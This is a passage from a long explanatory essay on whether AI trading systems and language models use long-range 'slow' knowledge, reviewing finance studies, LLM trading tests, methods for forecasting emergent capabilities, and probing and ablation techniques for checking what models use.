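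The loss of long-range information is still the less certain half of the result. Before adoption, the trades of funds that later adopted AI were more closely tied to third-year earnings than their partners' trades were, by 0.33. That lead may have been partly luck, and losing it accounts for more than half of the later fall of 0.53. A new manager also arrived at each fund on its adoption date and may have changed the fund for reasons unrelated to AI.

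In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which made software much better at reading text. In one test, the trades of existing AI funds then became more closely tied to near-term earnings and less closely tied to distant earnings. The near-term change just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a t-statistic of 1.93. The test also measures from the quarter when the transformer came out, although funds would have needed time to build anything with it. When satellite images of particular companies' sites became available, they had a similar effect on trades in those companies' shares.

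Huang and You offer two explanations. The first is that machine learning needs many examples, and long-range forecasting provides few. Ten years of quarterly data give fewer than 30 chances to check a three-year forecast, and most of those overlap. Earnings several years away also depend on the quality of management and competitors' actions, which were hard for AI to judge for most of this period. The second is that knowledge about the distant future takes longer to produce a profit, since a fund that can predict earnings two years away has to hold the shares through two years of unrelated shocks.

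More capable AI might overcome the first obstacle but would leave the second in place. The study can't separate the two for today's systems, because most of its sample predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Huang and You describe generative AI's usefulness for long-range financial forecasting as largely untested.

Mutual funds also have longer horizons than a trader who must sell tomorrow. To her, next year's earnings would be slow knowledge. The AI funds used more information about next year's earnings and apparently less about later years. Where AI funds owned more of a company, its share price reflected the next year's earnings more closely and third-year earnings less closely. A day trader who knows something about third-year earnings therefore has less reason to expect other people's orders to move the price in her favor soon.

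### Cheaper data about the near future

Stock analysts show a similar shift with no AI involved. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2021; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2024) examines the effect of alternative data, such as card payments, satellite images and social media posts. These data show how many people are shopping at a store this month, but much less about what the retailer will be selling in five years.

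Their model splits a company's later earnings into two parts:

later earnings = β × near-term earnings + growth.

The first part comes from the existing business and the second from new ventures. An analyst has to study each separately, and effort spent on one makes effort on the other harder. When cheap data make studying the existing business more rewarding, she does more of that and less work on new ventures. Her long-range forecasts may still improve if β is high, as it might be for a supermarket chain whose sales next year are a good guide to its sales in five years. Her forecasts are likely to get worse for a drug developer with a low β.

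Dessaint and colleagues measured accuracy by the R-squared between each analyst's forecasts for all the companies she followed and those companies' actual earnings. Accuracy rose from about 60% in 2000 to 70% in 2017 for forecasts one year ahead, but fell from about 40% to 30% for forecasts five years ahead. Many other things changed over those years, so they also studied StockTwits, a social network for investors that opened in 2009 and grew faster for some companies than for others. Analysts whose companies gained more followers there became better at forecasting less than a year ahead and worse at forecasting more than two years ahead, by similar amounts. The effect was stronger for analysts who followed more companies and so had less time to spare.

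An analyst who spends time on long-range questions has less time for short-range ones. A trading firm can run a second copy of its model on the long-range questions, so this trade-off should weaken as computing gets cheaper. The firm would still have to expect the second copy to earn more than it costs to run.

### What return forecasts rely on

When researchers train a trading model themselves, they can measure more directly which facts it uses. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu trained models to predict next month's return on nearly 30,000 US stocks. They gave the models 94 characteristics of each stock and eight measures of the wider economy, and tested them on data from 1987 to 2016. A neural network with three hidden layers did best, with an R-squared of 0.40%. Adding layers didn't help. For returns over a year, the best R-squared was 3.6%.

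Recent price movements, especially the previous month's return, mattered most to the one-month models overall. Company size, trading activity and volatility were also important, while valuations and accounting figures generally ranked lower. The simpler linear models relied heavily on recent price movements, but the more flexible models, which predicted better, used a wider range of information. In one of these, a large collection of decision trees, dividend yield (the dividend divided by the share price) ranked first. The models also made substantial use of the ratio of accounting value to share price across the whole market. So a more capable method can use slow-changing variables even when it is still rewarded over a one-month horizon.

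These rankings may understate the value of accounting data, because most of the accounting figures changed only once a year and reached the models several months late. When Gu and colleagues predicted returns over a year instead, recent prices became less important, though they still mattered a lot. Measures of risk and ease of trading became more important relative to recent prices, but most of the accounting figures that had ranked low for one-month predictions still ranked low. These results are dated by AI standards, since the largest network had five hidden layers, with only 32 units in the first.

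Blitz, Hanauer and colleagues (2023), in *The Term Structure of Machine Learning Alpha*, deliberately varied the reward horizon. According to LeCompte, in *Best Stock Return Horizon for Machine Learning Models?*, they trained four kinds of model on 206 stock characteristics, with separate versions for returns over one, three, six and twelve months. The versions trained on longer-term returns traded less and relied more on slow signals, especially value (whether a share is cheap relative to the business) and quality (whether the business is sound and profitable). Blitz and colleagues found that from 2004 to 2021, the longer-horizon strategies earned considerably more after costs than the one-month strategies, which had lost most of their earlier profits to high trading costs.

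The same kinds of model, given the same facts, therefore used slower knowledge when the reward was further away. Every version re-sorted the stocks each month, and the researchers measured its returns over the following month. So an investor paid by the month could have done better after costs by using a model trained on a longer horizon than her own.

At least three of the four authors work for Robeco, an asset manager with a commercial interest in such strategies, though the work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Quantpedia's *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies* summarises research by Cakici, Fieberg, Metko and Zaremba that was less encouraging about long forecasts. Using 153 characteristics of US stocks from 1972 to 2020, they found that machine learning worked best for short-term returns and small companies, while annual forecasts brought little economic gain.

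### Language models that read the news

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Lopez-Lira and Tang gave language models news headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked them whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the training data of their version of GPT-4 ended, so the model couldn't have been trained on the price movements that followed.

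On about 90% of days, a portfolio based on GPT-4's answers matched the direction of the market's first reaction. Investors couldn't have traded on that reaction, but prices kept drifting the same way for one or two more trading days. A strategy that bought after good news and bet on a fall after bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day from this drift, before trading costs. The drift was strongest for small companies and after bad news, and trading tends to be expensive in both cases.

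Larger models generally did better. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared them by Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above a safe interest rate divided by its volatility. GPT-4 scored 2.97 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.66, while most of the basic models scored below zero. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed no significant ability to predict the drift. Size isn't the whole explanation, since DistilBART-MNLI scored 1.26 with well under a billion parameters. Its developers had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to judging what a headline implies for a company.

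GPT-4 also needed no examples of how prices respond to news. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared it with systems that turned headlines into numbers and learned from actual returns. One of these scored 2.53 on overnight news, where it had about 106,000 observations, but only 1.71 on news from trading hours, where it had 26,000. GPT-4 scored 2.63 on the news from trading hours. What it had learned from predicting text apparently made up for the shortage of market data.

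It is less clear whether GPT-4 was using fundamentals. Recognising that a failed drug trial is bad for the company that ran it requires some knowledge of how drug companies make money, which changes slowly. But GPT-4 judged a headline without access to the company's accounts or share price, so it could rate the news as good even if the shares were already too expensive. The result shows a statistical benefit from general knowledge about business, but no evidence that GPT-4 tracked the value of any particular company.

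The kinds of news that produced profits support the same conclusion. Earnings reports are among the most direct news about fundamentals, yet prices drifted little after them because the market absorbed them almost at once. Prices drifted more after news of executives trading their own company's shares and after presentations at specialist conferences. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was also largest on such news. GPT-4 seems to have profited by understanding hard-to-interpret news sooner than other investors, who caught up within two days.

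That advantage shrank. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors were adopting language models, which would have made prices reflect news faster. However, a decline over less than three years could have other causes.

### Language models that trade

Testing a language model on past markets can give misleading results because the model may remember what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A model that trades well on 2022 data may therefore just be recalling that year, so its trading skill has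 to be tested in live markets or on data from after its training period.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reports the most favorable live result. Every trading day from April 2025, a language model searched the web and scored each of about 1,000 large US companies from −5 to 5. Chen and Pu calculated the return from buying the top 20 at the next morning's opening and selling them a day later. By January 2026 this strategy would have gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the market index. Its alpha, the return remaining after accounting for the market and several well-known investment styles, was 0.184% a day.

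The alpha has a t-statistic of 2.46, and it shrank quickly when the portfolio included more than the top few stocks. The lowest-ranked stocks did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that companies and their fans obscure bad news online, which makes good news easier to recognise. Since the model could read anything on the web, it may have looked at valuations, but the returns don't show which facts it used.

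Wang found no such skill. He ran six models from four companies on the US market in 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026. The agents chose among 56 large stocks once every five trading days. None of the 91 runs produced a significant alpha, and the agents' individual choices did no better than random stocks from the same industry on the same day. Some models may have remembered the 2020 and 2022 markets, but that should have improved their results.

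The agents clearly acted on news, since all five models that traded more than a few times favored the stocks with the most positive headlines. But a stock's news score had almost no relation to its return over the next five days, and two models that Wang tested without headlines earned just as much. In the 2026 data, he could detect no remaining price movement an hour after a headline came out. This fits the decline that Lopez-Lira and Tang saw, although they would also have expected the least drift in large companies like those Wang studied.

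Careless matching of news to prices can make news look much more useful than it is. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good earnings news and bet on a fall after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, but this let it trade at the 4 p.m. close on news published that evening. When it had to wait until the next opening, it lost 0.067% per trade.

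Other live tests suggest that general ability doesn't carry over to trading. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days and found that the models that led a popular chatbot ranking didn't lead in trading. In a foreign exchange test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, and didn't fully match the school's own tests of reasoning. But such rankings depend a lot on luck. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

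None of these tests establishes whether the agents took value into account. Wang's agents received recent returns, several measures of price trends, and news, but no valuation ratios, so they had little chance to show that they could use such ratios. More controlled experiments give some idea of how language models use prices and values.

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a stock's last twelve monthly returns, without its name or any dates, and asked it to predict the next month's return. The model predicted that recent trends would continue, raising its forecast by 0.39 percentage points for every extra point the stock had gained in the latest month. They then trained it further on examples from 2001 to 2011 that included the returns that followed. When tested on stocks from 2016 to 2024, the retrained model lowered its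 forecast by 0.12 points for every extra point, because it had learned that last month's winners tend to fall back a little. Training on one-month returns had replaced a bad rule about recent prices with a better one. It couldn't have taught the model to use fundamentals, because the model's inputs were only past returns.

Two simulations did allow for fundamentals, and their results differ. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models predicted the price of an asset whose fundamental value was 60. In the markets that produced bubbles, few predictions started from any estimate of that value, even a wrong one, and many extended the recent trend. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models traded against any gap between price and fundamental value. As they replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed fundamental value more closely.

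The difference may be how much the models had to work out for themselves. The traders in the second simulation perceived the gap accurately and only had to act on it. In *Machine Spirits*, a model first had to think of estimating the asset's value, for instance from its dividends, when it could more easily base its forecast on a run of rising prices.

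## Can the transition be forecast?

The trading studies all measured what existing systems did. To predict what a system will do before anyone builds it, a forecaster has to specify the slow variable, the measure of capability, the capability level at which the system will start using the variable, and how far off that estimate might be. A forecaster might predict, for example, that in mysteries it has never seen, a language model trained on 100 to 400 billion tokens will give the true culprit at least twice as much probability with the clues as without them. Anyone with such a model could check this, whereas the prediction that larger models will understand plots is too vague to test.

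For traders, a measure of capability would have to include the capability of other traders, because the value of studying a company depends on what the rest of the market can do. The methods below all come from work on language models, where researchers can vary capability one model at a time.

### Extrapolating the usable context length

The formula from Cagnetta and colleagues is the closest thing to a ready-made forecast. It uses the number of training tokens as its measure of capability. Increasing the usable context length, n*, tenfold takes 10^(2β) times as many tokens, where β is the rate at which correlations fade with distance. For TinyStories, β is estimated at 0.88 ± 0.06, which gives a central estimate of 58 times as many tokens and a range of 44 to 76. For WikiText, β is estimated at 0.94 ± 0.16, which gives a central estimate of 76 and a range of 36 to 158.

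The error grows with every further tenfold step. Suppose that 100 million training tokens, roughly the size of WikiText, give an n* of 30, which is about as far as the experiments reached. The table shows how much data the formula then requires for longer contexts. (Extending the TinyStories result this far would make no sense, because most of those stories end within 200 tokens.)

| Usable context | β = 0.78 | β = 0.94 | β = 1.10 |
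|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 4 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion |
| 3,000 tokens | 130 billion | 580 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| 30,000 tokens | 5 trillion | 44 trillion | 400 trillion |

The formula's estimate for 3,000 tokens, 70 billion to 1 trillion tokens of training data, is plausible. The model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves still gained from text about 2,000 tokens back, although it had seen less than a hundredth of the usual amount of data, which is under 100 billion tokens if the usual amount is 10 trillion.

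The figures for 30,000 tokens look too high. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and after Xiong and colleagues trained it further on long texts, its loss kept falling as the context grew to roughly 30,000 tokens. Starting from an n* of 50 instead of 30 would lower the middle estimate from 44 trillion to 17 trillion, which is still several times too much. One likely reason is that correlations in web text fade more slowly over long distances than over short ones, so β should be smaller at long distances. In one test of a Llama-style network on TinyStories, the rescaled loss curves overlapped best when β was between 0.6 and 0.7. At those values, increasing n* tenfold takes only 16 to 25 times the data. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this result, and they call it a pressing question whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts above 100,000 tokens.

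Even an accurate n* wouldn't show when a model starts to use a plot, and pairwise correlations can miss some clues completely. Suppose that in a large set of stories the gardener is guilty whenever either the train was late or the clock had stopped, but not both. Late trains and stopped clocks are then just as common in stories where he is innocent. Neither clue correlates with his guilt, no matter how much data we collect, but together they determine it. Real clues rarely cancel out this completely, but their pairwise correlations may still be weak.

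Combinations like this can be very hard to learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on strings of 16 random bits, each followed by a second string. Each bit in the second string showed whether the number of 1s among three particular earlier bits was odd or even. The networks made no progress for long stretches, then suddenly learned one output bit at a time. With strings of 32 bits, they could learn rules that used very few or nearly all of the earlier bits, but not rules in between. When the researchers steered a network's attention towards the right positions, it learned almost at once, so the hard part was finding which earlier bits mattered. A novel has thousands of times as many positions to search, although grammar and topic provide hints that random bits don't.

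### Ranking skills by how often they help

A forecaster could instead ask how often a piece of knowledge improves a prediction. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most useful pieces first. If the *k*th piece helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss that remains after a model has learned *n* pieces shrinks as n^(−α). A model also needs some minimum number of training examples to learn each piece, so it needs twice as much text to learn a piece that helps half as often.

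Suppose the minimum is 1,000 examples, one token in a hundred comes from a detective novel, and each novel has 100,000 tokens and reveals the culprit once. These numbers are all invented.

| Skill | Helps once in | Bits saved each time | Average saving per token | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation | 100 tokens | 1 | 0.01 bits | 100,000 |
| Repeating an unusual surname | 1,000 tokens | 5 | 0.005 bits | 1 million |
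| Working out the culprit | 10 million tokens | 3 | 0.0000003 bits | 10 billion |

The amount of data needed to learn a skill depends only on how often the skill helps. When parameters are scarce, the average reduction in loss also matters, and a small model would do better to use its parameters for almost anything other than identifying culprits. For both reasons, plot-dependent skills should appear late in training.

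Average loss would barely change when these skills appear. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent α of about 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, doubling the number of skills a model has learned removes only about 6% of its remaining loss.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on 500 odd-or-even puzzles, some far more common than others. The network learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real text, a few tokens became predictable at one particular model size, but most improved at several sizes, as if each drew on several skills. When they sorted a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

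The ranking depends heavily on what counts as one skill. Identifying the culprit requires keeping track of who was where and who knew what, which also helps with court reports, histories and gossip. If that ability improves one prediction in 10,000 across all text, a language model needs only 10 million tokens to learn it, a thousandth of the figure in the table. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills probably build on one another, but their quantization model treats them as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) summarises later research, which found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill and that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that loss also usually falls faster during training than the quantization model predicts. The quantization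 model gives a reasonable order in which skills arrive, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand about when a particular skill arrives.

### Predicting abilities from the loss

Developers can predict a model's average loss fairly well from its size and training data. But the loss doesn't determine what the model can do, so predicting it isn't enough to predict the model's abilities.

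Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems in the two languages, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

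The eight tests without a threshold included one in which the model answers questions about an article it has just read, and one in which it chooses what happens next in a described scene. Of the 12 tests, these two come closest to using a plot, though the passages are far shorter than a novel. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to that training text and that way of dividing it into tokens.

The approach has worked less well in other studies. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores followed the loss predictably on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell for one research group's models but improved steadily for those of another group, which used a different number of answer choices.

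Some forecasts may fail because the small-scale experiments behind them were careless. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) used models with 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. They found no usable pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 combinations the prediction was accurate. They warn that small errors build up as the extrapolation gets longer. They also rely on earlier evidence that equal loss means equal ability only when the training data stay the same.

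Average loss is the wrong starting point for forecasts about plots. Qiao and colleagues' formula for tokens that depend on distant text is more promising because it has already predicted a larger model's loss, but it doesn't distinguish a plot from an agency's name.

### Fine-tuning a smaller model

If current models still score at chance on a test, their scores provide no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way round this. Extra training on a particular task, known as fine-tuning, lets weaker models begin to succeed at it, and more examples let still weaker models succeed. Snell and colleagues described a model's score as

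score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where *B* is the score from guessing, *A* is how quickly scores improve, and *E* is the loss at which the ability begins. They measured how *E* changed with the number of fine-tuning examples, then extrapolated to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt.

Using only models with 3 billion parameters, they predicted the loss at which ability would begin on four tests that models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters had passed. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats. They then checked how early they could have made these predictions. For exam questions, they could use models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model. The difference was 3.9 times for maths problems and only about two times for the other two tests.

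A 4.3-fold lead in computing power gives little warning. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, each year the computing power available for training grows about 3.6-fold and better algorithms triple what each unit of it can do. At those rates, the lead lasts about 14 months if only computing power grows, and about seven if algorithms improve too. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had made predictions from models trained with a thousandth as much computing power, but only for abilities that had already begun to appear.

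Snell and colleagues also forecast how large a Llama 2 model would have to be to begin solving problems in a hard programming test. Models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none of them, and the estimated threshold was about 325 billion, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this at the time, and Meta never released a Llama 2 that large.

A researcher could apply the method to mysteries by fine-tuning small models on stories that stop just before the culprit's name, but fine-tuning may teach the models a shortcut. Gurung and colleagues' plot-hole detector may have learned to recognize a change in prose style, and a forecast based on a model like that would predict that models start using the plot much earlier than they actually do.

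Signs inside a model might give earlier warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting values. A transformer needs an attention head that attends to the previous token before it can copy a repeated phrase. The time at which this head formed predicted the order in which the 30 models learned to copy almost perfectly, typically 15% of the training run in advance. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the head also formed in all ten runs where Howe had made copying impossible to learn. A stricter rule that required more of the copying mechanism to be present gave no false alarms.

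The ability to follow a plot would be harder to predict this way, because its mechanism is less well understood than that of copying. The mechanism's components, such as tracking where characters are, also have other uses, so they could cause the same kind of false alarm.

### Is there a threshold to predict?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. As a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 59%, so steady improvement looks sudden. Tests that count only a model's top choice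 between "a" and "an" have the same problem.

How a task is scored doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues found a threshold on exam questions that remained when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. Some tasks also have a hard minimum, such as the retrieval problem described in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), which a transformer can't solve without a certain number of layers.

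Random variation between training runs also affects where the threshold seems to be. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different random starting values. Models with a single layer always failed. Once models were big enough to succeed at all, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, and the share doing well rose gradually with size. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump at a size well above the smallest that could succeed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of correct answers.

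Baherwani and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia models trained on ordinary text, with ten runs at each size. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, while some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

A forecast should therefore give a probability at each level of capability, such as a 20% chance that a model with 1 billion parameters will use the clues and a 90% chance at 10 billion. Developers train the largest models only once, so even exact probabilities would leave some uncertainty about the result. There may also be a threshold for some grades of use but not others. The benefit from distant text grew smoothly in Qiao and colleagues' models, but combining several clues looks more like the puzzles that networks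 learn suddenly or not at all.

### Does a longer horizon make training more expensive?

A well-known forecast of AI progress assumed that it does. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world economy. Her main formula was

training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples.

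The middle term is the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a model did well. All else equal, a task with a one-day horizon takes 86,400 times as much computation to learn as one with a one-second horizon. Cotra thought horizons from one second to several years were plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her middle estimate ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on the horizon.

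Cotra had reasons to take long horizons seriously. Natural selection may have shaped some important human abilities through feedback that took a generation to arrive. In reinforcement learning, a longer delay makes it harder to tell which action led to the result, and theory suggests that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the delay. But she expected models with short horizons to do much useful work, such as handling customer calls and writing routine code.

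If short-horizon training also supplies long-horizon knowledge, the formula can greatly overestimate how much experience a model needs. Suppose a skill takes a trillion samples to learn. If each sample lasts a day, that is 86,400 trillion seconds of experience. Now suppose a model can learn nearly everything it needs from a trillion one-second samples, then learn to apply it from a million day-long ones. The day-long samples add less than 9% to the first trillion seconds, and the total is about 80,000 times smaller than if every sample lasted a day. The weather model ACE2 learned much of what seasonal forecasting requires from six-hour steps alone.

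*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies AI trends, reached a similar conclusion but called the evidence weak. Most of the learning can happen during pre-training on short tasks, so applying the formula directly to a long task will overestimate the training compute it needs. The horizon is also hard to measure, because even a long task such as running a company gives some feedback early. The researcher suggested giving more weight to short horizons, and thought the formula might still work if applied to each stage of training separately.

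Cotra's forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, which by 2026 looked much too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the error came mainly from her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the real figure was closer to 200%. The essay argues that the choice of horizon mattered little, because the high and low estimates roughly cancelled out and a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as her full average.

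That is true of the average, but her shortest and longest horizons still lead to very different dates. Her middle estimates for them differ by a factor of ten million, a gap that would take nearly seven years to close at the essay's combined growth rate of about 10.7 times a year.

The essay also rules out a horizon of seconds because AI systems could already do tasks that take people hours and still weren't transformative. But the length of task a model can finish isn't the same as the horizon it was trained on. If a model can complete an hour's work after learning largely from next-token prediction, that is evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra's formula assumes. The evidence would be stronger if developers published how much of the later training rewarded whole tasks, and how long those tasks were.

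## How can one tell whether a system is using slow knowledge?

Anyone who forecasts that models will start using a story's plot at a certain size needs a way to tell when a model does so. Good predictions aren't enough evidence, because a model can also make them using a shortcut. Researchers can remove distant text and measure the loss, or look for the slow variable, such as the plot, in the model's internal state. They can also change that variable, either in the internal state or in the input while leaving the recent text unchanged.

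### Removing or scrambling distant text

The easiest test is to delete everything except the recent text and see how much the loss rises. A variant keeps the distant words but scrambles their order. "The colonel lent the gardener his key" and "The gardener lent the colonel his key" contain the same words, so if scrambling makes no difference, the model wasn't using information about who lent the key.

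*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that a recurrent network could use about 200 tokens of context and was less sensitive to word order in the more distant ones. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a transformer with 490 million parameters on old books. Text more than 2,000 tokens back hardly improved its average prediction, and scrambling up to 6,000 tokens of early text made no notable difference. However, distant text helped predict a few tokens, such as words that had last appeared thousands of tokens earlier.

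Averages hide these cases. In the government reports that Qiao and colleagues used, only 1.42% of tokens met their test for depending on distant text. They also identified the roughly 25% of tokens that the reference model predicted better from nearby text alone, which make a good control. If deleting the distant text raises the loss on both groups, the deletion has probably disrupted the model in some general way.

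Hiding distant text from a model can easily raise its loss for reasons other than lost information. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that about 60% of the attention in Mistral-7B goes to "sink" tokens, such as the one that opens the text. An attention head attends to a sink when it has nothing useful to retrieve. Forcing a head to spread that attention over the last 64 tokens did more harm than switching the head off. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), limiting a transformer to the nearest 64 positions raised its loss by 0.36 nats per token. If a limit like this also hides the sinks, some of the rise comes from losing them. A safer test keeps the opening tokens and replaces the rest of the distant text with an unrelated passage of the same length.

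Even a clean result shows only a statistical benefit, which may come from copying. When Oskin examined all 1,024 of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the ones that best predicted the next token from distant text all worked by copying, much as induction heads do. After "said the", for example, the heads copied "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Copying can itself depend on some knowledge of the story, though, since the heads often copied from a passage in the same scene or about the same person rather than from one with more matching words.

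Oskin also hid facts in long documents and asked about them. When the question named the item, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens away. When the question only described the item and shared no important word with the passage, such as asking about "the pet" when the passage mentioned "the cat", models did equally well from 1,000 tokens away. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, their success rate was 16% or less, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a retrieval test designed to avoid such word matches, because models can use them to pass ordinary tests.

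These facts were irrelevant to the text around them, like the hidden number in Tandon and colleagues' test. A real clue may change how a model reads the next chapter, and through that affect how it reads the last page, without the model looking the clue up directly.

Context attribution scores each passage by how much it contributed to an answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that researchers can check these scores by removing the top-ranked passages and seeing whether the answer's probability falls sharply. But deleting the decisive clue from a novel may not lower the probability if the model memorized the book in training, or if the clue is repeated and researchers delete only one copy.

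### Why decoding is not enough

A probe is a small program trained to read a variable from a model's internal state. A researcher could run a model on hundreds of mysteries, record its state halfway through each, and train a probe to predict the culprit from that state. If the probe succeeds on new mysteries, the state contains information about the culprit, though the model may not use it.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, applied this method to models' own future answers. They recorded the model's state at the end of a prompt, then let it answer. Their probes did better than chance at predicting the length of the answer, the number of steps in a solution and which animal would appear in a story. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models. They also predicted length much more accurately than the models' own estimates did. Dong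 and colleagues concluded that the models were planning their responses.

Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can predict later words even when the model has no plan. Suppose a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6 by only adding 2 to the last number. A probe that reads the 6 can learn to predict that the tenth number from now will be 26, although the model itself has no representation of 26. Similarly, a probe might identify the culprit from a state that records only how often each character has appeared, if the culprits in the probe's training set tend to be minor characters.

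They also repeated the animal experiment. Their probes again worked well on some models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They then took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced the model's entire internal state at the last token of one prompt with the state from the other. If that state determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other one. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either, since a "small, curious" creature could as easily be a mouse as a fox.

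The replacement affected only one token, so the models may have inferred the animal from earlier parts of the prompt, which they could still access. In that case, the animal was settled early, but the probe read it from a position that had little effect on the answer. Dong and colleagues had left open whether the representations they found influence the answer.

Probes are more informative when compared with the same probe run on an untrained network, and with a classifier that sees only which words appear. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) made the word-only comparison for moral judgements in a 1-billion-parameter model. The probe was trained on three kinds of sentence construction and scored 85% on a fourth, while the word-only classifier scored 60%. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) also recommends testing the probe under new conditions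 and measuring how well the variable predicts the internal state, as well as how well the state predicts the variable. For example, a probe trained to identify the culprit in country-house murder mysteries should also work on mysteries set on a spaceship.

### Changing the variable inside the model

To learn whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and watch the output. Ma and Rui did this to see whether models would switch to a new rhyme, and found that most ignored rhyme information that a probe could read at the line break. As good controls, they replaced the state at the rhyme word with zeros, and separately with the state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither change produced the new rhyme at more than a negligible rate, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause the switch. In Gemma 3, the one model that used the information at the line break,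 they traced the effect to five attention heads. Changing what those heads carried at the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

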